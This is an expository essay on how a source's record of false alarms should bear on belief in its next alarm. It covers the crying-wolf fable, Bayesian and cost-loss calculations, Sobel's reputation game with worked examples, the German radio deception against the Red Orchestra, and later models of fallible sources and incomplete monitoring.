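# Reputation and Crying Wolf: How a Source's Past Alarms Should Affect Belief in the Next One

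## How a record of past alarms bears on the next one

In Aesop's fable *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, a shepherd boy raises false alarms, so the villagers don't help him when a wolf really comes. The phrase "to cry wolf" comes from the fable, and several fields of research use it to name the problem of how much a source's record should count against its next alarm when some or all of its past alarms came to nothing. Meteorologists face this problem when they decide how often to warn of storms, and police forces face it when burglar alarms call them out to undisturbed houses. Economists have modeled it formally since Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), in which one agent must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain.

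In the Library of Congress' text of the fable *The Shepherd Boy & the Wolf*, a bored shepherd boy runs toward the village shouting that there is a wolf. The villagers drop their work and hurry to the pasture, where they find him laughing at them. A few days later he tricks them again. When a wolf does attack and he shouts as before, the villagers agree that he will not fool them a third time and stay where they are. The wolf kills a great many sheep. The fable's moral is that nobody believes a liar even when he tells the truth.

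The мoral of "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" is that false alarms lower belief in later ones. It does not follow that the villagers were right to stop coming, though readers tend to conclude this too. A villager may believe the boy far less than before and still be right to run to the hillside, because losing an hour matters much less than losing the flock.

### False alarms, lies and cheap talk

The source is the party that sends a claim, and the receiver is the party that hears it and must decide what to do. An alarm is a claim that an emergency is happening or about to happen. It is a false alarm if the event does not follow, whatever the source believed. A lie does depend on belief. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines it loosely as a statement that the speaker believes to be false. His formal version requires only that words have an accepted meaning and that the speaker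 has observed the state of the world. A message that means "the state is one of these" is then a lie if the state is none of them, regardless of the speaker's purpose or the listener's reaction. The traditional philosophical definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), also requires that the speaker intend the hearer to believe the statement. The boy who cried wolf lied under both definitions, since he had seen nothing like a wolf and wanted the villagers to come.

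A false alarm need not be a lie. The encyclopedia's example is a man who says that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, believes it, and is wrong. A lie can also turn out to be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner sends his interrogators to the cemetery, believing that his comrade is hiding somewhere else, and the comrade turns out to be there. Similarly, if a wolf had been hidden in the brush on the first afternoon without the boy knowing, his shout would have been both a lie and a true alarm. Katja Grace, in *how much should the ideal person cry wolf*, observes that people now speak of "crying wolf" whenever somebody is openly alarmed about something that turns out well, with little suggestion of deceit.

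An honest source reports what it believes, though it can be mistaken. A hostile source gains when the receiver acts wrongly. A source's reputation, written μ, is the probability the receiver assigns to the source being honest, given its record. Its credibility is how much its claim changes the receiver's belief about whether there is an emergency. An honest lookout with bad eyesight may have a perfect reputation but little credibility.

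The boy's shout is also what economists call cheap talk, a message that does not directly affect anyone's payoff and that the receiver cannot check before acting. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such messages can still matter because people respond to them, and those responses affect payoffs. In their example, a firm must give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding or an undemanding job, and only Sally knows her ability. If the wrong job would make her miserable, she has no reason to misstate her ability, and the firm can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, she will claim high ability either way, and the firm learns nothing from her claim.

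So a receiver of cheap talk has to ask what the speaker would gain from being believed. Sobel (2007), in lecture slides also titled *Cheap Talk*, states the general condition that the receiver can learn something only if the two parties have some interest in common. On a naive reading, this rules out communication with enemies. A known enemy is easy to deal with, because the receiver can ignore him. It is harder when the source may be a friend or an enemy, and the receiver then has to rely on the source's record.

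### From the record to a belief

Suppose an emergency occurs on 1% of occasions. An honest source sounds the alarm in 95% of emergencies and, by mistake, on 5% of other occasions. Over 10,000 occasions, the 100 emergencies produce 95 true alarms and the other 9,900 occasions produce 495 false ones. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16%, are true, even though the source is honest and fairly accurate.

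The 5% and the 84% in this example are easy to confuse. The 5% is the false-alarm rate, which EUMeTrain's teaching material for weather forecasters, *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)*, defines as the share of non-events for which somebody forecast the event. The 84% is the false-alarm ratio, the share of alarms that turn out false. When the event is rare, a low rate goes with a high ratio. *False alarms and close calls* (Barnes and colleagues, 2007) reports a similar ratio, 76%, for American tornado warnings in 2003. We should therefore expect a high ratio even from a decent source of warnings about rare events, and it is poor evidence of lying.

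Now let there be an even chance that the source is hostile, and let a hostile source sound the alarm on every occasion. Over 10,000 occasions of its own it produces 10,000 alarms, of which 100 are true. The receiver cannot tell which kind of source it has, so the two sets must go together: 195 true alarms out of 10,590, or about 1.8%. In general, if b is the base rate of emergencies, h the share of them that an honest source catches and f its false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

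P(emergency | alarm) = b[μh + (1 − μ)] / { b[μh + (1 − μ)] + (1 − b)[μf + (1 − μ)] }

with μ as it stood before the alarm. Reputation fell by half, from 1 to 0.5, and the probability of an emergency fell almost ninefold. The reason is that the alarm is evidence about the source as well as about the wolf. Only 590 of the 10,590 alarms come from an honest source, so the sound of the alarm alone takes the receiver's trust from 50% to under 6%, before anyone has gone to look.

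Once the outcome is known, the receiver uses the same rule to revise μ. The receiver multiplies the odds that the source is honest by the probability of the observed behaviour from an honest source, divided by its probability from a hostile one. For a false alarm, those probabilities are 5% and 100%, so each false alarm divides the odds by twenty. This supports the fable's moral so far, since a receiver who begins 99% sure that the source is honest is 83% sure after one false alarm and about 20% sure after two.

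A liar who always sounds the alarm is a crude case, however, because a single day of silence would clear any suspect. If the liar instead sounds it at random on a fifth of all occasions, a false alarm divides the odds that the source is honest by only four, and a true alarm multiplies them by nearly five. Each uneventful day on which the source stays quiet raises the odds by about 19%, so eight such days undo one false alarm. Because good conduct rebuilds trust, a hostile source can also build it deliberately by telling the truth for a time and then choosing when to "cash in", as Sobel put it in 1985.

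How fast trust should fall also depends on how likely the source said the danger was. In Kat Woods's *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* (2022), an honest boy warns of a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers find no wolf, conclude that his probabilities are wrong, and by the third day no longer come. They have treated his warning as if he had said a wolf was certain. Scott Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* calculates how much belief should change in a similar case. It compares two theories about arms deliveries to Ukraine, one on which each new weapon carries a 2% chance that Russia uses a tactical nuclear weapon and one on which the chance is zero. If the two theories start out equally likely, three deliveries without a nuclear strike lower the probability of the first only to 48.5%. Had the first theory put the chance at 98%, one uneventful delivery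 would have lowered its probability to about 2%.

This defence covers people who state their probabilities. A commenter on Woods's parable pointed out that a boy who just shouts "wolf" whenever he thinks the chance is above 5% is in a different position, and that villagers would understandably tune him out, as everybody does with car alarms. Listeners who hear only the shout have to estimate the probability from his record, which may mislead them. If villagers run out in time and the wolf leaves before they see it, they will remember a true alarm as a false one. A commenter on Grace's post raised this difficulty about successful warnings in general.

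### From belief to action

Let C be the loss from responding to an alarm, and L the loss from ignoring a real emergency, all of which a response would prevent. A receiver who thinks the emergency has probability p expects to lose pL by ignoring the alarm, and so should respond when p is greater than C/L. If C is 1 and L is 20, the threshold is 5%. After an alarm from the honest source, the probability of an emergency is 16%, so the expected loss from ignoring it is 3.2 and the receiver should respond. After an alarm from the source that is as likely hostile as honest, the probability is 1.8%, so the expected loss is about 0.37 and the receiver should ignore it. With these numbers, the receiver should respond only when more than about 86% sure that the source is honest. A receiver who began 99% sure falls below that level after one false alarm.

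Roulston and Smith's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (2004) applies this rule, a standard tool for valuing weather forecasts, to the fable. Six villagers each lose an hour worth $10 when they respond to an alarm, so C is $60. A wolf takes perhaps three sheep worth $200 each, so L is $600. The threshold is therefore 10%. A boy who wants what is best for the village should shout whenever the probability of a wolf is above that, and as many as 90% of his alarms might then be false. The villagers gave up on him at a false-alarm rate of about 67%, and Roulston and Smith suggest that they had not done a cost-benefit analysis.

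This argument correctly defends an honest boy with a low threshold for raising the alarm, but it is a weaker defence of the boy in the story. The 67% false alarm rate includes his last alarm, which the villagers could not yet know was true. When they heard it, both of his previous alarms had been false. They had also found him laughing, which is direct evidence that he lied and is not reflected in any false alarm rate.

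Even so, a known liar may be worth listening to if he also shouts when there is a wolf. Suppose that a wolf comes on one day in a hundred, that the boy always shouts when it does, and that he also shouts on one in ten of the other days. The probability of a wolf when he shouts is then 9%, just under the villagers' threshold. If he raises false alarms on only one in twenty of the other days, the probability is 17%, and the villagers should come. The fable doesn't give these numbers, so we can't tell from it whether the villagers were right to ignore him.

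A source and a receiver may have reason to tolerate different numbers of false alarms. Grace argues that if a wolf attack is a hundred times worse than the trouble of responding, preventing it is worth up to 99 false alarms. A commenter replied that the ratio may be 1 to 100 for the shepherd but 1 to 10 for his neighbours, in which case the twentieth false alarm is worth sending but not worth answering. A sensible receiver may therefore stop responding to an honest source.

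When false alarms make people less willing to comply with warnings, forecasters may do best to stay silent about some serious risks. Roulston and Smith model this effect. In their simplest version, forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the share of people who comply equals the probability at which forecasters start to warn. The best threshold is then about 58%, even when precautions cost next to nothing, so the public gets no warning of a disaster with a 50% chance. Roulston and Smith note that the UK Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather.

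### Three kinds of receiver

The receiver weighs expected costs. A source's reputation changes the receiver's belief by degrees, but the receiver acts differently only when that belief crosses C/L. This threshold falls as the potential loss grows. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 20, the receiver should respond above 0.1%, and the doubtful source's 1.8% would be more than enough. A source with a ruined reputation can therefore still get a response by claiming a larger disaster, unless the receiver also allows for liars having the most reason to make large claims.

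Other receivers ignore any probability below some cut-off, say 2%. They disregard the doubtful source's alarm whether the loss would be 20 or 20 million. The public in Roulston and Smith's model behaves like this at the extreme, never acting on warnings that come all the time, even if acting is free. Roulston and Smith compare this with research on people's reluctance to insure against improbable catastrophes. Reputation has the most influence on receivers of this kind. Once a source's record has pushed its claims under the cut-off, exaggeration will not win back the receiver's attention, which protects against a hostile source that inflates the stakes. The weakness is that small chances add up. Among fifty independent alarms, each with a 1.8% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is true is about 60%, yet this receiver ignores them all. An enemy who wants a real emergency ignored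 could send false alarms until nobody listens.

Some receivers rank one value strictly above all others, so that no amount of a lower value makes up for any loss of the higher one. Suppose a receiver ranks human life this way, above money, time and comfort. A source warns that lives are in danger, and responding would take only money and time. The receiver responds when the probability of a real emergency is 90%. It still responds if the source loses so much credibility that the probability falls to 0.1%, because it ranks a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a life above any amount of money or time. The receiver may know that the source is almost certainly lying, but this knowledge has no effect on what it does.

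Strict priority reduces C/L to zero in the cost-loss rule, so the receiver would stay home only if the probability were exactly zero. A record of false alarms does not lower it that far. In the worked example, even certainty that the source is hostile only returns the probability to the base rate of 1%. Taken literally, strict priority would have the receiver respond on days without an alarm, because the base rate is also above zero.

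A source's reputation matters again when responding to a false alarm also endangers the higher value. For example, a mountain rescue station with a single team puts lives above everything else, and a caller reports climbers in trouble in the north valley. If responding used up only fuel, overtime and sleep, the team would set out at a 0.1% chance that the call was true as readily as at 90%. But if there is a 2% chance that people elsewhere will die because the team is in the north valley, and the same number of lives are at risk in each case, the team should go only when the call has more than a 2% chance of being true. It should respond to the honest source, whose call has a 16% chance of being true, but not to the doubtful one, whose call has a 1.8% chance.

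Life still takes priority over money in this example, but the caller's record determines whether the station should send its team. Danger to the crew on an icy road would be weighed the same way, and a second team in reserve would lower the threshold again. A station that ignored the 2% would send its only team wherever a hostile caller wanted it.

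## Sobel's model: a hostile source tells the truth until the stakes are high

The liars in the calculations so far followed fixed rules. One always sounded the alarm, and the other sounded it at random a fifth of the time. A hostile source that understands how the receiver judges it can do better by choosing when to lie, and Sobel's 1985 paper analyses that choice as a game.

The source in the game is either a friend (the honest source) or an enemy (the hostile source), and only the source knows which. In each round, the source observes something the receiver cannot see, such as whether a wolf is near, and reports on it. The receiver acts, then learns the truth and revises μ. Each round brings a new situation and a new stake, w, which measures how much the outcome matters to both of them.

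Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, points out that Sobel assumes the honest source always tells the truth, so only the hostile source has a decision to make. It sometimes tells the truth to build its reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

In Sobel's account, a source becomes credible by supplying accurate and valuable information over time or by performing useful services. An enemy can do these things too. In *Reputation Pays*, a survey of reputation in politics, Salonen and Wiberg (1987) conclude that an enemy has reason to behave like a friend and that partnerships last until one partner exploits the other's trust. Sobel also sees a benefit. People can maintain long arrangements without binding contracts, because even a partner with bad motives behaves well while he values future dealings more than what he would gain from a betrayal today.

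### Why one lie is enough

In the earlier example, a false alarm only divided the odds that the source was honest by twenty, because honest lookouts sometimes make mistakes. In Sobel's model, an honest source never makes a false report, so one false report multiplies the odds by zero, and no number of later true reports can raise them.

From then on the receiver knows that it is dealing with an enemy. It could do the opposite of what the reports suggested if the enemy lied more than half the time, or follow them if the enemy lied less than half the time. The enemy therefore lies exactly half the time, and the receiver ignores the reports. So a hostile source gets only one lie that the receiver is inclined to believe, and has to choose when to tell it.

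Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, had already found a similar pattern in a model where a monopolist faces firms that may enter its market one after another. Fighting an entrant costs the monopolist 1, giving way costs nothing, and the monopolist gains more than 1 when a firm stays out. If everybody knows these payoffs, the monopolist gives way to the last entrant because there are no later firms to deter. It then has no reason to fight the second-to-last entrant either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier one.

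A small doubt about the monopolist's motives changes this result. Suppose the firms think there is a 10% chance that it profits from fighting, and that an entrant gains 1/2 if the monopolist gives way and loses 1/2 if it fights. An ordinary monopolist would now fight any early entrant to protect its reputation, so the firms stay out until only three are left, and the first of those three enters. By Kreps and Wilson's formula, an ordinary monopolist fights this entrant with probability one third, and a fight raises the monopolist's reputation for toughness from 10% to 25%. If the monopolist gives way even once, its reputation drops to zero permanently.

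The monopolist profits for as long as its rivals believe in its toughness. A hostile source is in a worse position, because every true report that the receiver believes helps the receiver. The source gains from its reputation for honesty only when it tells a lie that the receiver believes, and it loses that reputation when the lie is discovered.

### The German radio game

From late 1941 the Germans arrested members of the Soviet spy network they called the Red Orchestra, and captured its radio sets in Brussels, Paris and other cities. They kept many of the sets on the air and sent Moscow messages in the agents' names, an operation known in German as a *Funkspiel*, or radio game. Heinz Pannwitz, the Gestapo officer who took charge of it in Paris in 1943, later wrote an account that survives in translation in the CIA's *CARETINA's History of the Sonderkommando Rote Kapelle* (1959). CARETINA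 was his code name.

Pannwitz writes that the Germans at first used the sets to deceive Moscow as quickly as possible and to find more agents. They had recorded each Soviet operator's keying rhythm, and German operators learned to imitate it. When Moscow detected the deception on one set, the Germans dropped it and started again with another. Pannwitz was shocked by the messages he found when he took over. The army would release only insignificant details, so padding had replaced the original network's lively reports, and he was amazed that Moscow had not broken off contact.

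Pannwitz planned to send Moscow as much factual and interesting information as the Germans could safely give away, so that Moscow would believe in its success. He needed permission from the highest level, because until then everybody had treated the existence of every soldier as a secret. The CIA's covering note reports his claim that 90% of the intelligence sent to Moscow was factual, although some of it stayed true for only a few days or weeks. In Sobel's terms, Pannwitz built up the credibility of the sources he had, whereas the first operators lied at once and used up one source after another.

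He also built trust by doing favors. The CIA's *CARETINA's Report on the German-Controlled Internal Communist Party Radio Network in France* (1959) contains his story of Major Legendre, a resistance leader who believed he was working for Moscow. Legendre's contact was Kent, a captured Soviet agent working under German control. To convince Legendre of Kent's importance, the Germans released Legendre's wife from the Ravensbrück concentration camp and let Kent take the credit. Afterwards, according to Pannwitz, Legendre almost worshipped Kent.

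In the most instructive episode, the Germans used the credibility of a source they controlled to discredit a man before he could raise a true alarm. In September 1943 Leopold Trepper, the head of the network in western Europe, escaped from his guard in a Paris pharmacy. He could now tell Moscow that the Germans controlled its radios. The Germans put up wanted posters with his photograph and used Kent's radio to report, truthfully, that Kent had seen them and wanted instructions. Moscow replied that Kent should not help Trepper and that the French Communists should be warned, since the affair was probably a provocation. Pannwitz claims that within three days nobody in the party would deal with Trepper.

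Pannwitz's account is a better example of building trust than of exploiting it, because it does not lead up to one decisive lie. His stated aim was to split the Soviet Union from its Western allies, and accurate reports about those allies could serve that aim as well as false ones. In Sobel's game a true report can only help the receiver, but a real enemy may be able to do harm with selected truths. Its record of accuracy then gives the receiver no protection.

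Pannwitz's testimony should also be treated with some caution. He wrote from memory, without files, and the CIA officers who handled him noted that he wanted to show the Gestapo in a favourable light and to justify this kind of operation. The officers also had a British study, which proposed that Trepper and Kent had secretly told Moscow of the German control. They thought that Pannwitz's account, if accurate, weakened this theory, but they did not rule it out. If the British were right, Moscow kept listening to a source it knew was hostile, and the officers thought the share of true reports might explain why.

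### A two-period example

A two-report version of Sobel's model shows how the hostile source balances the two uses of its reputation. As in Morris, the model uses squared losses with a separate weight on each period.

In each period the state θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The source observes it and reports 0 or 1. The receiver chooses an action a between 0 and 1, then learns the state. The receiver loses w(a − θ)², and a hostile source gains that amount. The stake w is 1 in the first period and 5 in the second, and both parties know this from the start. The source's starting reputation is 0.40, so out of 100 such sources 40 are honest and 60 are hostile.

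With squared losses, the receiver does best by setting its action a equal to the probability that the state is 1. If it thinks a report is false with probability x, its best action is therefore x away from the reported state. It loses wx² if the report is true and w(1 − x)² if the report is false. A source that the receiver knows to be hostile lies half the time, so x is 1/2 and the source gains w/4. Over both periods, such a source would gain 1/4 + 5/4 = 1.50.

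The calculation starts with the second period, because the hostile source's earlier choice depends on how much its reputation will help it then. Reputation has no use after the second period, so the hostile source lies if the receiver is more likely than not to believe it. When its reputation in that period, μ₂, is above 1/2, it always lies and gains 5μ₂². When μ₂ is below 1/2, it cannot profit from always lying, because the receiver would then act as if its reports were false. It mixes truth and lies so that the receiver thinks each report is equally likely to be true or false, and it gains 5/4, the same as a known enemy. Reputation therefore has no value to the hostile source in the second period unless it exceeds 1/2, and this source starts at 0.40.

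Now let p be the probability that a hostile source lies in the first period. The receiver thinks that the first report is false with probability x = 0.6p. If the report turns out to be true, Bayes' rule raises the reputation to

μ₂ = 0.4 / (1 − 0.6p) = 0.4 / (1 − x)

The hostile source compares two plans:

lie now: (1 − x)² + 5/4

tell the truth now and lie later: x² + 5μ₂²

If every hostile source told the truth at first, a true report would not distinguish the two types. Reputation would stay at 0.40, waiting would bring only 1.25, and an immediate lie would bring 2.25. If every hostile source lied at first, a single true report would prove honesty, and a hostile source that sent one could collect 5.36 by waiting, against 1.41 from lying. Neither pattern can last once the receiver understands it. The hostile source must therefore mix, at the rate that makes the two plans equally good. Setting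 them equal gives

(2.25 − 2x)(1 − x)² = 0.8

which holds at x ≈ 0.303. The hostile source then lies in the first period with probability of about 0.50, and one true report lifts the reputation from 0.40 to about 0.57. Since this is above one half, a hostile source that has waited lies for certain in the second period. Lying at once gives it 0.49 + 1.25, and waiting gives it 0.09 + 1.64. Both come to about 1.74 before rounding, compared with 1.50 for a known enemy.

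Of the 100 sources, about 30 of the 60 hostile ones lie at the first opportunity and expose themselves. The other 30 tell the truth, which leaves 70 sources with a clean record. Of those 70, 40 are honest, which gives the 57%. All 30 remaining hostile sources will lie about the larger matter.

So the first report has a 30% chance of being false, and the second, from a source with a clean record, has a 43% chance. Although the receiver has good reason to trust the source more after the first report, it should be less confident that the second is true, because it knows that any hostile source still in the game was waiting to lie until the stake was larger.

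Listening to the source reduces the receiver's average loss over the two periods only slightly, from 1.50 if it ignored every report to about 1.44. Even when the source is honest, the receiver loses about 1.00, because suspicion keeps its actions far from the true reports. If the first report were the only one, a hostile source with a reputation of 0.40 would lie 83% of the time, enough to make its reports worthless. With a second, higher-stakes report ahead, it lies only half the time, so the first report has some value.

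### Small truths before a large claim

If the second stake rises from 5 to 20, a hostile source has more to gain by waiting, so it lies in the first period with a probability of only about 0.40. Of the 60 hostile sources, 24 lie and are exposed. The other 36 tell the truth and remain among the 76 sources with a clean record, so one true report raises a source's reputation to only about 0.53.

| Second stake | Early lie rate of a hostile source | Reputation after one true report | Chance that the first report is false | Chance that the second is false after a true first | Hostile source's total gain | Gain if known to be hostile |
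|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 40% | 33% | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 30% | 43% | 1.74 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 24% | 47% | 5.58 | 5.25 |

A clean record on small matters is weaker evidence when both parties expect a larger claim to follow. As the second stake grows without limit, the chance that a hostile source lies in its first report falls towards one third. Its reputation after a true report falls towards one half, at which point a liar gains nothing from it. But when the stakes are equal, a true first report makes the second more believable.

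Telling the truth about a large matter is better evidence that a source is not hostile than telling the truth about a small one. If the stakes come in the opposite order, 5 first and 1 second, a hostile source lies about the large matter with a probability of 0.78, because only the small matter remains. A source that tells the truth about the large matter raises its reputation from 0.40 to 0.75. A receiver that only counts true reports would treat this record and the one in the earlier example as equal.

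The last two columns of the table show that a hostile source gains surprisingly little by telling the truth first, at least against this receiver and from this starting point. Its advantage over a known enemy is 0.11, 0.24 and 0.33 in the three cases, and would stay below 0.39 however large the second stake became. Waiting to lie also brings no more than lying at once, because the receiver's suspicion adjusts until the two are equal.

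A hostile source that starts with a good reputation behaves differently. Suppose its reputation starts at 0.80 and the stakes are again 1 and 5. Lying immediately would bring it 1 + 1.25 = 2.25, while waiting brings 5 × 0.80² = 3.20, so it is certain to tell the truth about the small matter and lie about the large one. The receiver learns nothing from the true report, because both types were sure to send it, and the reputation stays at 0.80. With these stakes, the same happens from any starting reputation above about 0.67. This pure form of the pattern requires a receiver that already trusted the source for some other reason.

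### Where the assumptions give way

In Sobel's model, a source remains either a friend or an enemy throughout, but the Soviet radio sets changed hands. They had carried honest reports before the Germans seized them, so the Germans took over a reputation that others had earned. According to Pannwitz's second account, Moscow also trusted Trepper and Kent because it had trained them and sent them out itself. If an enemy can capture a source, the source's reputation should decline over time even if its record stays clean. A receiver that trusts a source at 0.95 and estimates the risk of capture at 5% a month should trust it at only about 0.57 after ten months of silence. If a friend may also replace an enemy, a single old lie should not permanently discredit the source.

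Sobel's enemy also wants the receiver to be wrong in either direction, while many liars want to mislead in only one. The bad adviser in Morris's model wants the receiver to choose a higher action whatever the state. The shepherd boy was similar, since he wanted the villagers to come whether or not there was a wolf. His shouts therefore deserved suspicion, but his silence was still fairly good evidence that he had seen no wolf.

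The example assumes that honest sources are never wrong and that the receiver learns the truth after each report. If honest sources can err, one false report no longer proves that the source is hostile, and if some lies go undetected, a source with a clean record may still have lied.

The assumption that both parties know the stakes in advance is important. Salonen and Wiberg observe that players often know a game must end without knowing how many moves remain. Suppose the second report, with its stake of 5, has only a one-in-five chance of coming, and neither party knows beforehand whether it will. Its expected stake is then 1, and the hostile source behaves as in the first row of the table. It lies in the first report two times in three because the second may never come, and a true first report raises the source's reputation to 0.67.

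If only the source knows that a large occasion is coming, the same record is much weaker evidence about the source. A hostile source is then certain to tell the truth on the small matter and wait for the large one, so a true report on the small matter leaves the source's proper reputation at 0.40. The receiver therefore cannot judge a run of true reports without some idea of what the source expected when it sent them. An enemy that can choose or create the large occasion, as the Germans could with their wanted posters, has this advantage from the start.

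The example depends heavily on the receiver working out when a hostile source will lie. Suppose instead that the receiver knows hostile sources lie about half the time and applies that figure to every report, whatever the stake. After one true report, it gives the source a reputation of 0.57, as before. It then halves the 43% chance that the source is hostile and concludes that the second report has a 21% chance of being false. The correct figure is 43%, because a hostile source that has waited for the large stake is certain to lie about it.

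Against this receiver, a hostile source that tells the truth first and then lies gains about 3.18, compared with 1.74 against the receiver that reasons fully. Lying at once would still bring only 1.74, so every hostile source that understands the situation will wait. The receiver's average loss rises to about 2.03, well above the 1.50 it would lose by ignoring all reports. Laboratory experiments can test whether people reason this way. If they do, a hostile source gains from telling the truth first mostly because the receiver, though it updates its trust correctly, does not consider what an enemy with a clean record would do next.

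## Models in which honest sources err and some lies go undetected

In Sobel's model, an honest source always knows the truth and reports it, so one false report permanently exposes a hostile source. Few real sources always know the truth. A careful lookout sometimes mistakes a dog for a wolf, and a well-informed analyst gets some forecasts wrong. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to sources whose information is good but imperfect.

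In Benabou and Laroque's model, the sources are insiders and financial gurus who know something about an asset's value. In Gelsomini's description, an insider may make a false announcement and trade on the mispricing that follows. When events contradict the announcement, the public can't tell whether the insider lied or made a mistake. Benabou and Laroque conclude that a dishonest insider can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding out.

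### A false alarm that may be a mistake

Suppose a wolf is near on half of all evenings, and a lookout reports "wolf" or "no wolf" every evening. A hostile lookout reports the opposite of what it saw half the time. Honest and hostile lookouts then sound the alarm equally often, so an alarm alone is no evidence of whether the lookout is honest. The receiver starts with a reputation μ of 0.80, meaning that out of 100 such lookouts, 80 are honest and 20 are hostile.

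If lookouts always see correctly, one false alarm takes μ from 0.80 to zero.

Now suppose every lookout misjudges one evening in ten. If all 100 sound the alarm, 8 of the honest ones and 10 of the hostile ones will be wrong, so after a false alarm μ is 8/18, or about 0.44. Three correct reports would then raise it to 0.82.

After a false alarm, the next alarm is also more believable if honest lookouts can make mistakes. If they never do, the false alarm shows the receiver that the lookout is hostile, and a hostile lookout is right half the time. The fallible lookout with a reputation of 0.44 has a 44% chance of being honest, and honest lookouts are right nine times in ten, so its next alarm has about a 68% chance of being true. Before the false alarm, the fallible lookout was less believable than the infallible one, at 82% compared with 90%.

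A hostile lookout can make its reputation last longer by lying less often. The table assumes that the receiver knows how often hostile lookouts lie. It uses the average rate at which the odds that a lookout is honest decline, but individual records would vary widely.

| Lying rate of a hostile lookout | Share of its reports that are false | Effect of a false report on the odds of honesty | Effect of a true report | Reports before μ falls from 0.80 to 0.20 | Lies told by then |
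|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | divided by 5 | multiplied by 1.80 | 5 | 3 |
| 25% | 30% | divided by 3 | multiplied by 1.29 | 18 | 5 |
| 10% | 18% | divided by 1.8 | multiplied by 1.10 | 94 | 9 |
| 5% | 14% | divided by 1.4 | multiplied by 1.05 | 346 | 17 |

The hostile source can now tell several believable lies instead of one, and it can tell more in total if it spaces them out. But spacing them out means waiting longer for each one, so a source in a hurry will still lie often and lose its reputation quickly.

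A better record doesn't help much against a source that lies on one evening in twenty, because its lies are hard to tell from honest mistakes. Benabou and Laroque argue that where the public can't easily verify what insiders say, the authorities may need to restrict insiders' trading. This takes away the profit from lying without requiring anyone to tell lies from mistakes.

### Why a false reputation wears away

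Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove that under fairly general conditions a hostile source can't keep its good name forever.

In the paper's game, which is not specifically about messages, a long-lived player meets a succession of partners, each of whom plays once. The long-lived player is either "committed", behaving the same way in every round whatever happens, or "normal", acting to maximize its own payoff. Partners see a public signal that depends on the long-lived player's action, but never the action itself. In the paper's example, a normal player earns 2 by treating a trusting partner fairly and 3 by cheating. With a distrustful partner, it earns 0 by playing fair and 1 by cheating. If the game lasted a single round, a normal player would cheat, the partner would expect this and be distrustful, and each would get 1.

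The theorem has three conditions:

- Every signal can follow every action, so no single signal proves what the player did.
- Different actions produce different frequencies of signals, so partners could identify any fixed way of behaving if they watched for long enough.
- Partners have a single best response to the committed behaviour, and a normal player who meets that response would rather do something else.

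If these conditions hold, then in any equilibrium the probability that the partners assign to a normal player being committed falls towards zero in the long run. This doesn't happen to a player who really is committed, so the theorem gives no reason to expect honest sources to lose their reputations.

To see why, suppose a normal player's reputation settled at some level above zero. New signals would no longer change it, so partners must expect normal and committed players to behave alike, and they would respond with trust. But a normal player prefers to cheat a trusting partner, and it now loses almost nothing by doing so, because one more bad signal barely changes partners' beliefs. So it cheats a little, its signals begin to differ from a committed player's, and its reputation starts to fall again.

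The argument would fail if partners could see each action perfectly, because a single lapse would reveal the normal player. Partners could then stop trusting it from that point on, and that threat may be enough to keep it honest indefinitely. This exception doesn't apply when the committed player acts partly at random, because no single action then identifies the player, even to a partner who sees them all. An honest lookout that makes mistakes is much like this committed player, even if the whole village learns whether each alarm was true.

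Cripps and colleagues note that the dishonest insider in Benabou and Laroque's game also reveals itself eventually, at least in equilibria where behaviour depends on the past only through the current reputation. This is compatible with the claim that the public never fully finds out, because the insider's reputation can approach zero without ever reaching it.

The theorem doesn't say how long the decline takes, which may be very long. In the table above, the reputation of a lookout that lies on one evening in twenty takes almost a year of daily reports to fall from 0.80 to 0.20. With monthly reports, the same fall would take 29 years. Reputation can also be very valuable in the meantime. Cripps and colleagues recall an earlier result by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, which shows that a sufficiently patient normal player can expect to earn, on average, nearly as much as it would by committing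 to fair play. Both results can hold because the early rounds, when the player still behaves well, count for most of that average. Partners may therefore prefer to deal with the player early.

*Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships*, a companion paper by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), extends the result to players who can't observe what their partners believe about them. The theorem fixes a player's type at the start, so it is harder to extend to players whose type changes. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson take this as a reason to build models in which the type can change, as happened with the captured Soviet radio sets, so that partners never become certain of it.

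### A score that misses some lies

In the models so far, the receiver learns whether each report was true. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026) drop this assumption in *Dynamic Persuasion*. They model a seller of refurbished phones on an online marketplace who knows whether each phone is good or a lemon. Each buyer sees only the seller's description and a public score. The seller always describes a good phone as good. When the phone is a lemon, the seller either admits it and loses the sale, or lies. The lying rate, u, is the share of lemons the seller lies about.

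The platform records every admission, but it records a lie only if somebody detects it, which happens with probability γ. Good phones and undetected lies leave the score unchanged because the platform can't tell them apart.

The score, r, estimates how often the seller is honest about lemons. It is therefore not the same thing as the reputation μ. Each admission moves the score a small fraction ρ of the way to 1, and each detected lie moves it the same fraction of the way to 0. Over many lemons, a share 1 − u leads to admissions that raise the score by ρ(1 − r), and a share uγ leads to detected lies that lower it by ρr. The score comes to rest where these balance:

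(1 − u)(1 − r) = uγr

Solving for r gives

r = (1 − u) / ((1 − u) + uγ)

If a seller lies about half of the lemons and the platform detects a fifth of the lies, then out of 100 lemons the platform records 50 admissions and 10 lies. It misses the other 40 lies, so the score settles at 50/60, or about 0.83, although the seller is honest about only half of the lemons. The proportion of good phones affects how fast the score moves but not where it settles.

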